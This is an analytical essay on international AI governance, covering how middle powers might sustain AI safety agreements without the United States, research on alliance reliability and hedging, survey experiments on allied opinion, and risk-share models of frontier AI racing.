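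The threshold protects early signatories, because none of them has to defy a superpower alone. The EU, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia have well over 20% of world GDP, so the economic half of the threshold looks achievable. But they have only about 9% of the world's population, so they would need India, or several countries the size of Indonesia, Brazil and Nigeria. Each of these could ask for concessions, as Russia did. The United States could also pressure members one at a time, and a large threshold gives it more chances to do so before any obligations take effect.

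*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty that is "conditional" in a different sense, because the duty to pause depends on a test result rather than the number of members. Governments would oversee any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. They would have to pause its development if their AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models, found the risk unacceptable. Scholefield and colleagues think the treaty would have to include the United States and China to be effective.

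The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, proposes the reverse order in its *Summary* (2026). The United States and China, which lead the field by a wide margin, would agree first, and other countries would join later. This would avoid restraining only the followers, but the remaining partners could not keep a commitment going on their own, because they could do nothing until both leaders agreed. The two countries said in May 2026 that they would reopen their talks on AI safety (Chatham House, *In the face of growing AI cyber threats*, 2026), but talks are far short of the ban that MIRI wants.

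### What leverage partners have

Partners make things that American AI companies need. The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of the machines that print the most advanced chips. South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips use. Ariga (2026) argues in *Racing Ahead, Falling Apart* that this dependence gives middle powers influence over the terms on which they cooperate with Washington, and that Pax Silica is a good place to use it.

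Cutting off supplies would be the most forceful use of that influence and probably the least credible. ASML's direct customers are chipmakers, above all in Taiwan and South Korea, so an embargo would hurt other partners before it hurt American AI developers. ASML's machines contain American parts, so Washington can restrict their sale too. A memory embargo would work faster, but the Korean companies would lose their best customers and help Micron, their American competitor. Under either embargo, chips already in American data centres would keep running.

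Ariga recommends safety conditions on purchases instead. Pax Silica's members would agree on requirements for AI systems, such as independent audits, accident reports, and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail. Companies that did not comply would lose access to the members' shared computing, supply chains and joint projects. This would give developers a commercial reason to accept tests that the American government had declined to require, and would be much less provocative than an embargo.

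The weak point in this view is that the partners depend on American technology. Allied armies want AI that works with American systems, and Ariga compares them to countries that bought the F-35 fighter and now rely on American software updates. Their forces could end up using systems that never passed the checks their governments endorse. Ariga also sees an opening in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. In February 2026 the company refused to remove safeguards from its models, and the government banned them, yet American forces still used its Claude model in strikes on Iran. Ariga treats this as proof that Washington cannot control military AI alone. It could equally be a warning to partners, because American forces used the model in war despite the conditions its supplier had set.

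Partner states can influence developers more directly by controlling access to their markets. Franklin (2026) proposes that middle powers set mandatory rules for every model offered in their territory, including duties to disclose safety practices and report incidents. Companies that wanted customers there would comply, whatever their own government had signed. *Treaty-Following AI* raises the possibility of a similar condition for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves), with middle powers admitting only those that meet certain standards. The EU's AI Act already bars systems that break its rules from the European market. But such rules cover only what companies sell there, so they do not apply to a product while its European release is delayed, or to a model that a developer uses only for its own research.

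Governments might do better by bargaining with AI companies as a bloc. Chatham House points out that these companies want their customers' trust and have their own reasons to avoid widespread disruption. After Anthropic restricted its Mythos model in 2026 because of its hacking abilities, Britain's AI Security Institute was able to test it and the EU was offered access after talks, but most other governments had no access. Chatham House thinks middle powers could get more by negotiating together, but it accepts that they will not break American and Chinese dominance of the technology.

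All these measures work better if partners share the cost of retaliation. If Washington answered a Dutch export condition with tariffs on Dutch goods alone, the Netherlands would bear the whole cost of a benefit everyone enjoyed. A coalition could promise compensation or joint counter-tariffs. Carney, Ariga and Franklin do not say in their plans who would pay.

### Restraining the wrong states

The most serious objection is that an AI commitment without the United States would bind countries that build few of the dangerous systems. It would resemble the bauxite association after Australia left. It could even make matters worse if it slowed the more careful developers and let the others move ahead. Ariga accepts that international norms lose relevance if the leading developers abstain.

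The strength of this view depends on what the commitment covers. A promise not to train dangerous frontier models achieves almost nothing if the signatories have no such models. A promise about military use can achieve more, because many armies that build no frontier AI still buy it. If South Korea keeps a human in charge of decisions to fire, it reduces the risk of an accident on its own border, whoever made the software. Rules on reporting incidents are also useful, since failures will happen wherever people use the technology.

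Continuing a commitment on training frontier models makes sense only if it changes what the leading power or its companies do. Franklin acknowledges that the United States may carry on regardless, and hopes to influence it through China. If middle powers and China agreed on safeguards, American supporters of regulation could argue that safety need not mean losing the race, and a new administration after 2028 might join. This plan depends on China accepting limits while its main rival has none, and Franklin concedes that much of the argument relies on hope.

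The hope that the United States will return has better support. *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026) reports that about half of the states that leave an organisation eventually rejoin it, and that one state's exit does not usually lead others to leave. The United States returned to UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, in 2023, partly because it did not want China to shape global standards in its absence. It might return to AI standards for the same reason if other countries had kept them going.

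But a departing power can take years to return. The United States was out of UNESCO for about 20 years the first time and five the second, and it is due to leave again at the end of 2026. A cultural agency can wait that long, but AI rules written for the models of 2026 would be badly out of date by 2031. The remaining partners would have to keep revising them, and would need enough access to American models to know what the rules should cover.

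## Whether perceived reliability predicts hedging

A partner that expects the United States to return to a commitment can afford to wait, while one that has given up on it needs a substitute. Both decisions depend on how reliable the partner thinks the leading power is. Theories of hedging assume that this judgement changes what governments do, which combines three claims:

- a leading power that breaks a promise, or threatens to, looks less reliable to its partners;
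- people who consider it less reliable want different policies, such as higher defence spending or more independence;
- governments then adopt those policies.

A broken promise may not lead to hedging, because partners may excuse it, voters may lose faith in Washington but still want the same policies, or governments may ignore their voters. Researchers have fairly good evidence that threats and broken promises reduce trust in a state, weaker evidence that lost trust changes what people want, and very little evidence that isolates the effect of lost trust on policy.

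### Whether states remember broken promises

Cold War strategists such as Thomas Schelling thought that a state's commitments were linked, so backing down in one place would invite challenges everywhere else. The political scientists Jonathan Mercer and Daryl Press later looked in the historical record for reputations formed this way and found few. Mercer drew on psychology to argue that people tend to attribute conduct they dislike to character and conduct they welcome to circumstances. A state that backs down has done what its opponent wanted, so the opponent attributes the retreat to circumstances and does not expect another. Press found that Nazi leaders in the 1930s and American policymakers in the Cold War judged an opponent by its power and its interests in the dispute at hand, and hardly by its record.

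Mercer's theory implies that a state that fails to help an ally risks more damage to its reputation among allies than among enemies. Its partners find the failure unwelcome, so they should attribute it to the state's character and remember it.

Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo (2015), in *Revisiting Reputation*, argued that the sceptics had looked for evidence in the wrong place. By the time a crisis starts, leaders have already factored an opponent's past behaviour into their view of its interests, so they have little reason to mention that behaviour. Before Argentina invaded the Falklands in 1982, for example, its foreign minister reasoned that Britain would not fight for the islands because it had given way over Suez and Rhodesia. A historian who read only the records from after the invasion would find no direct evidence of that reasoning.

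They then tested the idea on 2,332 militarised incidents from 1816 to 2001. They counted a state as having backed down if it yielded without using force, and they assumed the effect faded by a tenth of its original size each year. A state that had backed down the year before was more than twice as likely to face a new challenge as one that had not done so for ten years, even after they accounted for how many disputes each state got into. The increase was smaller, about 60%, for challenges from states that had only watched the original dispute. Backing down over territory made a new territorial challenge more than 15 times as likely, but backing down over other matters had no statistically significant effect on territorial challenges. A change of leader did not remove the effect, so a new president may not restore partners' trust.

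*The Credibility Myth Revisited*, a blog post by a critic who studies American threats, objects that these data do not measure reputation. The objection has some force because the data record what states did, not what others thought of them. A weak state might back down often and attract many challenges even if no one consults its record. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo reduce that risk by controlling for military power, and their result holds when they compare each pair of countries only with itself over time.

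Their study also concerns enemies deciding whether to attack, while hedging is a choice allies make. The limited evidence on allies points the same way. In War on the Rocks, Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo cite research showing that states that uphold their alliances attract more partners and get better terms than states that break their word. *Previous commitments & future promises* reports similar work by Douglas Gibler, which found that leaders who had violated one alliance were less likely to form another. The pattern extends beyond defence, as Schmidt found that after a state leaves a treaty, the other members ratify fewer agreements with it. All of this evidence is about new agreements, however, and a partner that already depends on the leading power has much less freedom to refuse.

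### How often allies keep their word

A partner could try to estimate American reliability from how often allies in general have kept their promises in war. Estimates of that rate range from 23% to about 75%, because researchers disagree about what counts as keeping a promise.

Storm (2023), in *Measuring alliance reliability*, a report for Norway's defence research institute, traces the disagreement over how often allies keep their commitments. Two early studies measured only whether states joined their allies' wars, and found that 27% and 23% of alliances were reliable by that standard. In 2000 Brett Ashley Leeds and colleagues pointed out that many treaties promise only neutrality or consultation, and that others apply only to certain enemies or regions. When they counted only promises that a war had actually triggered, the figure rose to 74.5%, and *Alliance Reliability in Times of War*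 (2003) again found about 75%. Berkemeier and Fuhrmann (2018), in *Reassessing the fulfillment of alliance commitments in war*, extended this approach to 2003 and found 50%. A newer recount, *What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?*, puts the figure at about two-thirds over two centuries. It also finds lower reliability after 1945, especially in alliances with many members, but attributes their low figure to a handful of closely related cases.

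| What the researchers counted | Period | Promises kept |
|---|---|---|
| Whether states joined their allies' wars | 19th century to 1965 | 23–27% |
| Whether they did what the treaty text required | 1816–1945 | 74.5% |
| The same, with later wars added | 1816–2003 | 50% |
| The same, defence pacts only | 1816–2003 | 41% |
| A newer recount with updated data | About 200 years | About two-thirds |

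In Berkemeier and Fuhrmann's data, the United States fulfilled none of its alliance commitments after 1945, yet most of its alliances lasted. Storm blames the method, which counts only wars between states and credits an ally only if it joins the fighting. This yes-or-no measure cannot record partial help, such as the military measures short of war that American forces took in the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1958. The wording of treaties matters too. The American promise under the Southeast Asia Treaty Organization covered only communist aggression, so it did not oblige Washington to help when India fought Pakistan in 1971, although a separate agreement of 1959 did oblige it to.

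Wars are also a biased sample, because an alliance that deters attackers is never tested in war. Suppose that 80 of 100 alliances are completely reliable, 20 are worthless, and attackers can partly tell which is which. They attack 5% of the reliable alliances and 40% of the worthless ones, which produces four wars involving reliable alliances and eight involving worthless ones. Allies then keep their promises in only four of 12 wars, or 33%, although 80% of the alliances were reliable. It is just as easy to overestimate reliability. As Nieman and Gibler point out, alliances in peaceful regions rarely break because nobody calls on them, so an unbroken record may only reflect a lack of threats.

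Most governments stayed in their alliances with the United States, although any that believed the American score of zero would have left decades ago. They must therefore have judged Washington's reliability by something else, such as the forces it kept nearby or the interests it had at stake.

### Why allies may not want loyalty

Partners may not want every promise kept. In *What Allies Want*, Iain Henry argues that allies look for reliability, which differs from loyalty. He defines a reliable ally as one that poses no risk of abandonment or entrapment. His main case is the crisis of 1954–55, when Communist China threatened islands that Chiang Kai-shek's Nationalist government held near the mainland. American officials feared that disloyalty to Chiang would weaken their other alliances. But the other allies were more afraid of a war with China and encouraged Washington to limit its support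 for him.

The insurance example can show why. In it, an ally with 90% confidence in the leader expected to lose 1 through abandonment. Suppose there is also a 1% chance that the leader draws the ally into another country's war, which would lose it 100. This adds 1 to its expected loss. If the leader then proves its loyalty by standing behind a reckless third country, the ally's confidence rises to 100% and its expected loss from abandonment falls to zero, but the chance of an unwanted war rises to 3%. The ally's total expected loss rises from 2 to 3, so it would have preferred a less loyal leader.

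Henry's *Reliability and Alliance Interdependence* develops the argument through five cases from America's Asian alliances, using declassified documents. Research on the Vietnam War supports the argument. According to H-Diplo/ISSF's *Article Review 112 on Divided Priorities*, allies often oppose their protector's distant wars because they fear these will leave it too exhausted to defend them. If such a war drags on, they start looking for other ways to protect themselves, so the leader's loyalty to one partner makes another hedge.

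The 2021 withdrawal from Afghanistan is a more recent test. In a discussion published by the Cato Institute, Joshua Byun of Boston College uses survey data on allied opinion to dispute the common belief that America needs a reputation for resolve to be credible. In the 2025 survey of foreign policy experts by Preble and colleagues, views of American bases depended on what respondents feared. Indo-Pacific experts who worried most about China's military thought by almost two to one that a base would make their country safer, while two-thirds of those whose main worry was something else thought it would make their country less safe.

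If Henry is right, the effect of a broken promise on a leading power's reliability depends on the partner. The breach alarms partners that face a similar danger and reassures those that feared a wider war. A statistical study that averages the two groups could find almost no effect even when both have reacted strongly.

### What a threat of withdrawal does to public opinion

The best test of whether doubt changes what voters want is an experiment first presented as *Anticipating the Cost of Withdrawal*. On 28 and 29 October 2024, a week before the American presidential election, political scientists surveyed 2,973 adults (992 in Britain, 976 in Germany and 1,005 in Sweden). Donald Trump and Kamala Harris were nearly tied in the polls, so the researchers could plausibly tell people that either would win.

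All participants read a short description of NATO and its 2% spending target. A control group read nothing else. The threat group saw an electoral map showing a predicted Trump victory and read that he would not protect allies who missed the target, but would encourage Russia to "do whatever the hell they want". The reassurance group saw a map showing a predicted Harris victory and read that her commitment to NATO was "ironclad". The maps differed only in who won Pennsylvania.

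People then said whether their government should raise or lower the share of its budget spent on defence. They also rated three arrangements: continued cooperation in NATO, closer defence cooperation with the EU, and national autonomy, meaning making defence decisions without consulting other countries. They could support all three. The researchers converted the five-point answers to a scale from 0 to 1, which the table shows as 0 to 100.

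| Support for | Threat group compared with | Difference | Statistical strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher defence spending | Reassurance group | +2.88 points | Strong |
| Cooperation in NATO | Reassurance group | −2.1 points | Significant only at the 90% level, or 95% with control variables |
| National autonomy | Control group | +3.9 points | Strong |
| EU defence cooperation | Either group | None detected | – |

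These changes are small. One step on the five-point scale is worth 25 points, so a gain of 2.88 points is equivalent to about one person in nine moving up one step. NATO and EU cooperation remained popular in all three countries, and autonomy remained the least popular choice.

The countries reacted differently as well. Support for spending was 5.7 points higher among Germans who read the threat than among Germans who read the reassurance. In Sweden the difference was smaller and not significant. In Britain both messages raised support for spending above the control group's level, so there was no clear difference between them. Support for NATO fell by 4.5 points in Britain, with no detectable fall in Germany or Sweden. The two main effects therefore came mostly from different countries, so it would be wrong to conclude that the typical European loses faith in NATO and for that reason wants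 a bigger army.

The researchers also checked whether people turned to autonomy because they had lost confidence in their allies. The threat reduced confidence that NATO allies would help against a Russian attack by 0.023 on the 0 to 1 scale. Full confidence, compared with none, went with 0.232 less support for autonomy. Multiplying the two gives the part of the effect that ran through confidence:

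(−0.023) × (−0.232) ≈ 0.005

The total effect was 0.039, so lost confidence explains about a seventh of it. Anger may explain some of the rest, since Blankenship's earlier experiment in two NATO countries found that American threats slightly raised support for burden sharing but also provoked anger and distrust. The one-seventh estimate is uncertain because the researchers could randomly assign the messages people saw but not their confidence. The question was also about NATO allies in general, so the answers may not reflect all of the doubt about Washington.

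Surveys in Asia suggest something similar. In *Crafting Commitment*, a 2025 dissertation, Leppo found that South Koreans who considered an unreliable ally trusted the agreement less and wanted less military integration. In Taiwan, Wang, Cheng and Hsiao (2026) used panel data, which follow the same people over time, to link growing scepticism about the United States to Trump's transactional foreign policy. That scepticism included fears of entrapment as well as abandonment.

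Public confidence in American reliability has fallen much further than any experiment could push it. Pew polls reported by Smeltz in *Transatlantic Publics Lose Confidence That Allies Will Help in Event of Attack* show that between 2022 and spring 2026, the share of people who called the United States a reliable partner fell from 83% to 39% in Germany, 83% to 31% in Sweden, 73% to 34% in Italy and 85% to 57% in Poland. Yet Italians oppose higher defence spending, which suggests that doubt alone does not make people want to arm. Poland had the smallest fall of the eight European countries where confidence dropped, but it spends the largest share of its GDP on defence of the eight. Many Europeans, including majorities in nine countries, also expect relations to improve under a new American president, which gives them less reason to demand expensive alternatives now.

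### Nuclear promises

A partner's confidence in its protector should matter most for nuclear guarantees, because the partner relies on a promise that the protector has never had to carry out. In August 2024, Webley-Brown and Sukin surveyed about 6,000 people in the United States, Britain, Australia, India and Israel, asking them to imagine the American government in 2028 (*Divisions at Home, Broken Promises Abroad?*, 2025). They randomly varied five features: the president's party, whether the president was moderate or very partisan, which party controlled Congress, whether government was divided, and how polarised the public was.

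| Feature of American politics | Favourable view of the US government | Belief that its nuclear protection is reliable |
|---|---|---|
| Highly polarised public | −17.6 points | −5.3 points |
| Very partisan president | −14.6 points | −4.0 points |
| Divided government | −8.7 points | −4.0 points |
| Democratic rather than Republican president | No significant effect | No significant effect |

A leading power can evidently lose credibility without breaking a promise, since the imagined governments had broken none. People expected a divided country to act slowly or to change course after the next election. The president's party made no measurable difference, and a smaller survey in Britain and the United States in June 2025 gave similar results. This undercuts the hope that changing the president would be enough to restore trust. Polarisation damaged America's popularity more than three times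 as much as belief in its protection, so polls about whether people like the United States are a poor substitute for asking whether it would help.

Preble and colleagues' survey of experts gives only partial support to the belief, held by many American strategists, that nuclear guarantees stop allies from building their own weapons. South Korea's programme in the 1970s fits that belief. In the survey, demand for American nuclear protection varied with the threat that respondents ranked first. Of those most worried about China, 88% wanted protection, compared with 78% of those most worried about Russia and 54% of those most worried about polarisation at home. Yet fewer than half of the China group thought that hosting American nuclear weapons would make their country safer.

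Few respondents wanted their country to acquire nuclear weapons, and in 14 of the 23 countries without them, none did. Support was about twice as high in Europe as in the Indo-Pacific. In interviews, European experts talked mainly about abandonment, while those in Asia also feared entrapment. The regional gap therefore fits the idea that doubt about protection encourages proliferation. But the two regions differ in many other ways, and Preble and colleagues recruited people through colleagues' recommendations, so the sample does not precisely represent any population. A South Korean expert warned them that pollsters seldom ask whether people would accept the costs of acquiring nuclear weapons.

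European voters seem more open to a shared alternative. Smeltz reports polls in which more people favour than oppose a European nuclear deterrent independent of the United States, except in Hungary and Austria. Such a deterrent could rely on French and British weapons, so its supporters do not necessarily want another country to acquire nuclear weapons.

### Whether opinion changes policy

Officials and experts, who are closer to decisions than voters, were slower to worry. Davidson (2026), in *Elite perceptions of the US’ commitment to NATO*, interviewed 92 policymakers and analysts from six leading NATO allies in 2023 and 2024. Only about half were concerned about America's future commitment. Some of them worried about Trump's possible re-election, and others expected the rise of China to draw American forces away from Europe whoever was president. An official who expected that shift would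 prepare for withdrawal regardless of which promises the United States had made or broken.

Voters can still constrain these officials. Webley-Brown and Sukin cite research across 58 countries which found that foreign opinion of the United States affects how governments behave towards it. They also cite studies showing that military officers and British members of parliament take public opinion into account. Public opposition also helped to push New Zealand out of ANZUS, its alliance with Australia and the United States. However, New Zealanders objected to nuclear weapons and had not lost faith in American protection, so the case shows that voters can break up an alliance but not that doubts about an ally's reliability lead them to do so.

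The timing also fits poorly with the idea that public doubt drives policy. European defence spending began to grow much faster in 2022, when more than 80% of Germans, Britons, Swedes, Poles and Dutch people still called the United States reliable. It was still growing quickly while half of Davidson's interviewees were unconcerned. Estonia spends more than 5% of its GDP on defence, although its public is divided over any further increase. Governments may act on intelligence and military advice long before voters change their minds, and voters may then follow their governments. In that case, the public doubt measured in polls would be a result of policy rather than its cause.

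### Threat, dependence and demands

The European cases are hard to interpret because Russia became more dangerous while the United States became less dependable. IGCC's *Why Democracies Aren’t More Reliable Alliance Partners* notes that after the invasion of Ukraine, President Biden promised to defend "every inch" of NATO territory. Poland still raised its military budget by 60% and asked to host American nuclear weapons, and Latvia brought back conscription. Those governments may have doubted Biden, or they may have believed him and still wanted more protection. As in the insurance example, greater danger can justify a hedge even when confidence in the ally has not changed.

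Threat can make doubt look more influential than it is, while dependence can hide doubt's effect. If researchers included many partners that were too dependent or too afraid of retaliation to hedge, they might wrongly conclude that doubt has no effect. Dependence can also grow out of past trust. As *International reputation and alliance portfolios* (2019) points out, states often rely on their allies' strength so they can spend less on their own militaries, which can leave them worse off with an unreliable ally than with none. The partners that trusted the leader most may therefore be the least able to react when it proves unreliable.

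The leading power's demands create a different problem, because a government that raises its budget after a threat may be insuring itself or complying. This also affects the 2024 experiment. The threat group read that America could not be trusted, that Russia might attack and, again, that Washington wanted higher spending. All groups had read about the 2% target, so it alone cannot explain the result. But the reassurance group did not read that missing the target would bring punishment, so some people in the threat group may have wanted to comply rather than hedge.

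Cause and effect can also run backwards. South Korea refused to help against Iran before Trump cut its military exercises, so a researcher who compared the two only at the end of the year might mistake the refusal for a response to lost confidence. Nuclear guarantees have a similar problem. Protectors give them to countries in danger, which are also the most tempted to build a bomb, so a simple comparison of countries with and without guarantees could make them look useless at preventing proliferation even if they worked well.

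### How to separate the causes

An improved survey experiment would vary each of these factors separately. People would read about an imaginary country, with versions differing in whether its protector is reliable, whether the protector demands higher spending, whether its neighbour is peaceful or threatening, and whether it has another source of protection. These four factors make 16 versions of the story. With 3,200 people, 200 would read each version, and each factor would divide the sample into two groups of 1,600.

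That would be large enough to detect effects of the size found in 2024. If answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, the standard error of the difference between two groups of 1,600 is about 0.9 points:

√(25²/1,600 + 25²/1,600) ≈ 0.88

The study would then have about an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of 2.5 points. It would be worse at showing whether doubt matters more when the threat is high, because that comparison has twice the standard error and would need about 12,800 people for the same precision. The survey should also ask about a choice the protector would dislike, such as buying weapons from its competitors, because nobody would do that to please the protector.

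Studies of imaginary countries cannot show what governments do, so researchers would also need to follow real ones. They could question the same officials and experts in, say, 25 partner states every six months. Each person would estimate the chance of a crisis, the chance that the United States would help, and the chance that it would punish a partner for hedging. Asking for these estimates separately would help researchers distinguish a change in confidence in Washington from a change in the fear of war. Researchers would also keep a dated list of American demands and sort each partner's decisions into those that met a demand and those that reduced its dependence on the United States.

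The 2028 presidential election would be the natural moment to study, particularly if it is close, because partners could not adjust fully in advance to a result they could not predict. Partners might trust the winner far more than Trump while the threats from Russia and China stay about the same.

| If hedging mainly reflects | Partners should respond by |
|---|---|
| Doubt about the leading power | Slowing or dropping their alternatives, most of all where confidence recovers most |
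| Threat | Carrying on as before, with the largest efforts nearest the danger |
| The leading power's demands | Cutting back what Washington had asked for if it stops asking, while leaving other plans alone |

Some partners would continue projects simply because they had already signed the contracts, so new decisions, such as whether to order a second batch of European satellites, would be more informative than total spending. The survey would also have to begin in 2027 to collect answers from before the campaign, since partners will start to adjust as soon as they think they know who will win.

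## How AI agreements differ from security guarantees

Research on alliances is a good guide to AI agreements only where they serve roughly the same purpose as a promise of defence, and many serve other purposes. They fall into three kinds.

A restraint agreement limits what its members build or how they use it. The A Coruña declaration on military AI is a mild example. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a far stricter draft, under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop all progress towards superintelligence.

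A shared-knowledge agreement covers tests of AI models, reports on their risks and warnings about incidents. The best-known product of such cooperation is the International AI Safety Report, backed by 29 governments. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which complements that report, suggests that even competitors benefit from certain verification methods, common risk-management standards and shared risk evaluations.

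An assured-access agreement promises a partner a supply of models or the chips that run them. The United Arab Emirates has one with the United States. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) says the Emirates had to accept American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China.

| | Security guarantee | Restraint | Shared knowledge | Assured access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
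| Where does the danger come from? | An outside attacker | Every developer, including the leader's | Accidents and misuse anywhere | The supplier's power to stop supplying |
| Can the leader exclude one partner? | Largely | No | Only from what it keeps secret | Yes, down to a single user |
| Can a partner supply the good alone? | In part, with its own forces | Only its own share | Much of it, if it can get at the models | Only older or weaker models |
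| Who carries out the promise? | The leader's armed forces | Companies, under government rules | Companies and public testing institutes | Companies, under government licences |
| How does a breach show? | Openly, when war comes | Perhaps never, without inspections | As silence or a late report | At once |
| What legal form is usual? | A treaty | Declarations so far, with treaties proposed | Declarations and voluntary reports | Contracts, licences and political deals |

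### When the danger comes from the leader

A security guarantee involves a protector, an ally and a third country that might attack. A restraint agreement needs no third country, because the leading power's own companies create much of the danger. If the United States limits what its companies build, Japan becomes safer from accidents in American laboratories and from whatever Washington might do with unmatched AI. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) addresses the second danger, warning that foreign governments might be extremely concerned if only America had AI that outperformed people at nearly all mental work. It suggests, as one possible remedy, writing respect for sovereignty into the specifications that govern how a model behaves.

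An ally that fears abandonment wants its protector closer, but a partner that fears the leader's AI wants the leader to slow down and has a reason to keep its distance if the leader refuses. Myers's account of allied hedging assumes that the protector and the threat are different countries. When they are the same country, partners' doubts should lead to something closer to ordinary hedging between great powers.

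Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe two promises that a leader could make to calm such fears. It could agree to keep the major states' AI roughly level, for example through caps on computing power or shared use of the best models. Or it could pull ahead but promise not to build anything that threatened other countries' security, such as a missile shield that would make their nuclear weapons useless. Aarne and Petrie call both promises guarantees, although the leader is promising to hold back rather than to come to anyone's aid. They warn that if the leader pulls ahead, weaker states may be too far behind to do much when somebody invents a dangerous technology that the parties had not foreseen.

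### Who keeps the promise, and who can check

A president can order the army to honour Article 5 but depends on private companies to carry out an agreement to restrain AI. In September 2026 the heads of Nvidia, OpenAI, Google, xAI, Anthropic and Meta put their names to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They promised internal safety controls, a team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) points out that the accord is voluntary, sets no penalties and puts no limit on how fast the companies develop AI. Foreign governments that rely on the accord therefore depend on the six companies' boards to uphold it.

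A partner therefore has to judge the companies as well as the government. If it sees an 80% chance that Washington will stick to a policy, and an 80% chance that the companies will comply if Washington does, the promise has a 64% chance of holding. Companies can also make a promise more reliable, since they may keep testing their models and publishing the results after their government loses interest.

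Armenia could see in 2020 that Russian troops had not come, but a state that breaks a promise of restraint can hide it for much longer. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) describe in *Governing dual-use technologies* how the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then ran a secret weapons programme from 1973 to 1991, with more than 50,000 staff. The convention has no inspectors. Western governments learned the programme's true size from two defectors, one who reached Britain in 1989 and another who reached the United States in 1992.

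AI chips that recorded and reported their own use would make cheating harder, and Aarne and Petrie explain how rival governments could design and inspect such chips together. But these chips would not help inspectors find a secret data centre that used ordinary ones. Until inspection is much better, a partner could easily distrust a leader that was complying or trust one that was cheating. A broken promise of access is the easiest kind to notice. Users knew immediately when Anthropic's most advanced models went offline in June 2026.

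### What partners' own restraint can achieve

Suppose AI development creates 100 units of risk worldwide. The leader's companies create 70 of them, a rival power's companies 25 and the partners' companies 5. The partners' share is small because few of them build the most capable models. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) defines an AI middle power as a jurisdiction with no frontier developer, which can influence how companies deploy a model but not how they create it.

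If the leader leaves an AI restraint agreement and its partners keep to it, the partners remove at most 5 units of risk, and less if their researchers and customers move to the leader's companies. An ally that loses its protector can do far more for itself. In the earlier free-riding example, the partner replaced a quarter of its lost protection. Poland can use its tanks to defend itself whatever Washington does, but a Polish ban on dangerous training runs would not stop one in Texas.

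The table compares the partners' options. The last column gives the harm to a single partner whose defences, such as secure computer networks and good emergency planning, stop half of whatever reaches it.

| What the partners do | Leader | Rival | Partners | Total risk | Harm to a partner that can stop half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70 | 25 | 5 | 100 | 50 |
| Stop all their own risky work | 70 | 25 | 0 | 95 | 47.5 |
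| Persuade the leader to cut its risk by a tenth | 63 | 25 | 5 | 93 | 46.5 |
| Build a frontier developer that adds 10 units | 70 | 25 | 15 | 110 | 55 |
| Build it and use it to win a cut of a seventh | 60 | 25 | 15 | 100 | 50 |

A modest change in the leading power's behaviour would reduce the risk to partner countries more than closing all their own risky projects would. Defences would reduce a country's own risk even more, but would not protect its neighbours. Expecting defences to stop half the harm is probably realistic for cyberattacks but much too optimistic for an AI system that escapes human control, because a partner's firewalls may no longer help by then.

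Gan's model, which describes companies rather than states, also shows how little one party can achieve by itself. Three AI companies race through a period of very fast progress. A catastrophe would ruin all of them, but each takes into account only a third of the danger its own speed adds, and each wants to win the market. They finish in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe, a figure Gan takes from a published scenario rather than estimating it. A rule binding all three would lengthen the period to 69 months and cut the chance to 6%. If just one company adopts the slower pace, the other two cut the share of their computing power they use for research from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 57%. That reduction is 27% of the one achieved by the common rule.

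In that model, the restrained company makes up a third of the industry, and its rivals adjust because it was a serious competitor. Partners that create a twentieth of the risk and have no leading company should expect much less adjustment. But Gan leaves out persuasion. A group of countries that showed people could live well under strict rules might change minds in the United States, an effect that calculations of risk shares would not capture.

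### Defences and rival models

When an ally builds up its forces, it usually makes both itself and its protector safer. In AI, augmentation can make a partner safer or add to the danger, depending on what the partner builds. Better cyber defences and a public institute that can test models reduce a partner's exposure without speeding up anyone's AI development. They are also fairly cheap. Woodward and Rogoyski put the cost of independent testing and training skilled staff at tens of millions of dollars a year, whereas on current trends a single training run for a large frontier model will cost more than a billion by 2027. But the institute needs access to models, and if Washington or the companies shut it out, it can study only older systems and ones that anyone may download.

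If a partner state built its own frontier developer, it would add another competitor to the race. In Gan's main set-up, adding a fourth company raises the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 81%, because each company has one more rival to beat and takes into account a smaller share of the danger it creates. In another version, where each new company adds its own danger, companies sometimes slow down, but the total risk still rises in every case Gan calculated. Both versions assume identical companies, so they may overstate the risk from a cautious public laboratory that had no market to win. Yet a government that had spent heavily on catching up would be under pressure to show results, which might make its laboratory less cautious.

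Supporters of building frontier models reasonably reply that capability gives a state a say in the rules. The draft by Scher and colleagues supports them. The council that would run the agreement starts with only the United States and China, and the draft expects it to admit other states with significant power or specific leverage over AI development. A partner with neither would be subject to rules it had no part in writing. Brookings argues more moderately for some capacity, saying that middle powers need enough bargaining power to keep dependence from becoming subordination.

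In the last row of the risk table, this reply adds 10 units of risk from the new developer. To return to where they started, the partners would have to use their new influence to get the leader to cut its own risk by at least 10 units, a seventh of its total. They might manage this, but *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that AI development in more countries would make a deal harder, since there would be more governments to satisfy and the two great powers could no longer simply bring their allies along.

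Cost may keep allies from building their own frontier models. The policy writer Anton Leicht estimates that an allied effort to reach the frontier would cost about $500 billion over four years, according to Reed (2026). The G7 countries other than the United States could afford that, but Leicht thinks it probably won't happen, because they would have to borrow for a venture that has no business case and that Washington could obstruct. In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht instead recommends building models somewhat behind the frontier at home and importing the best ones through several separate deals.

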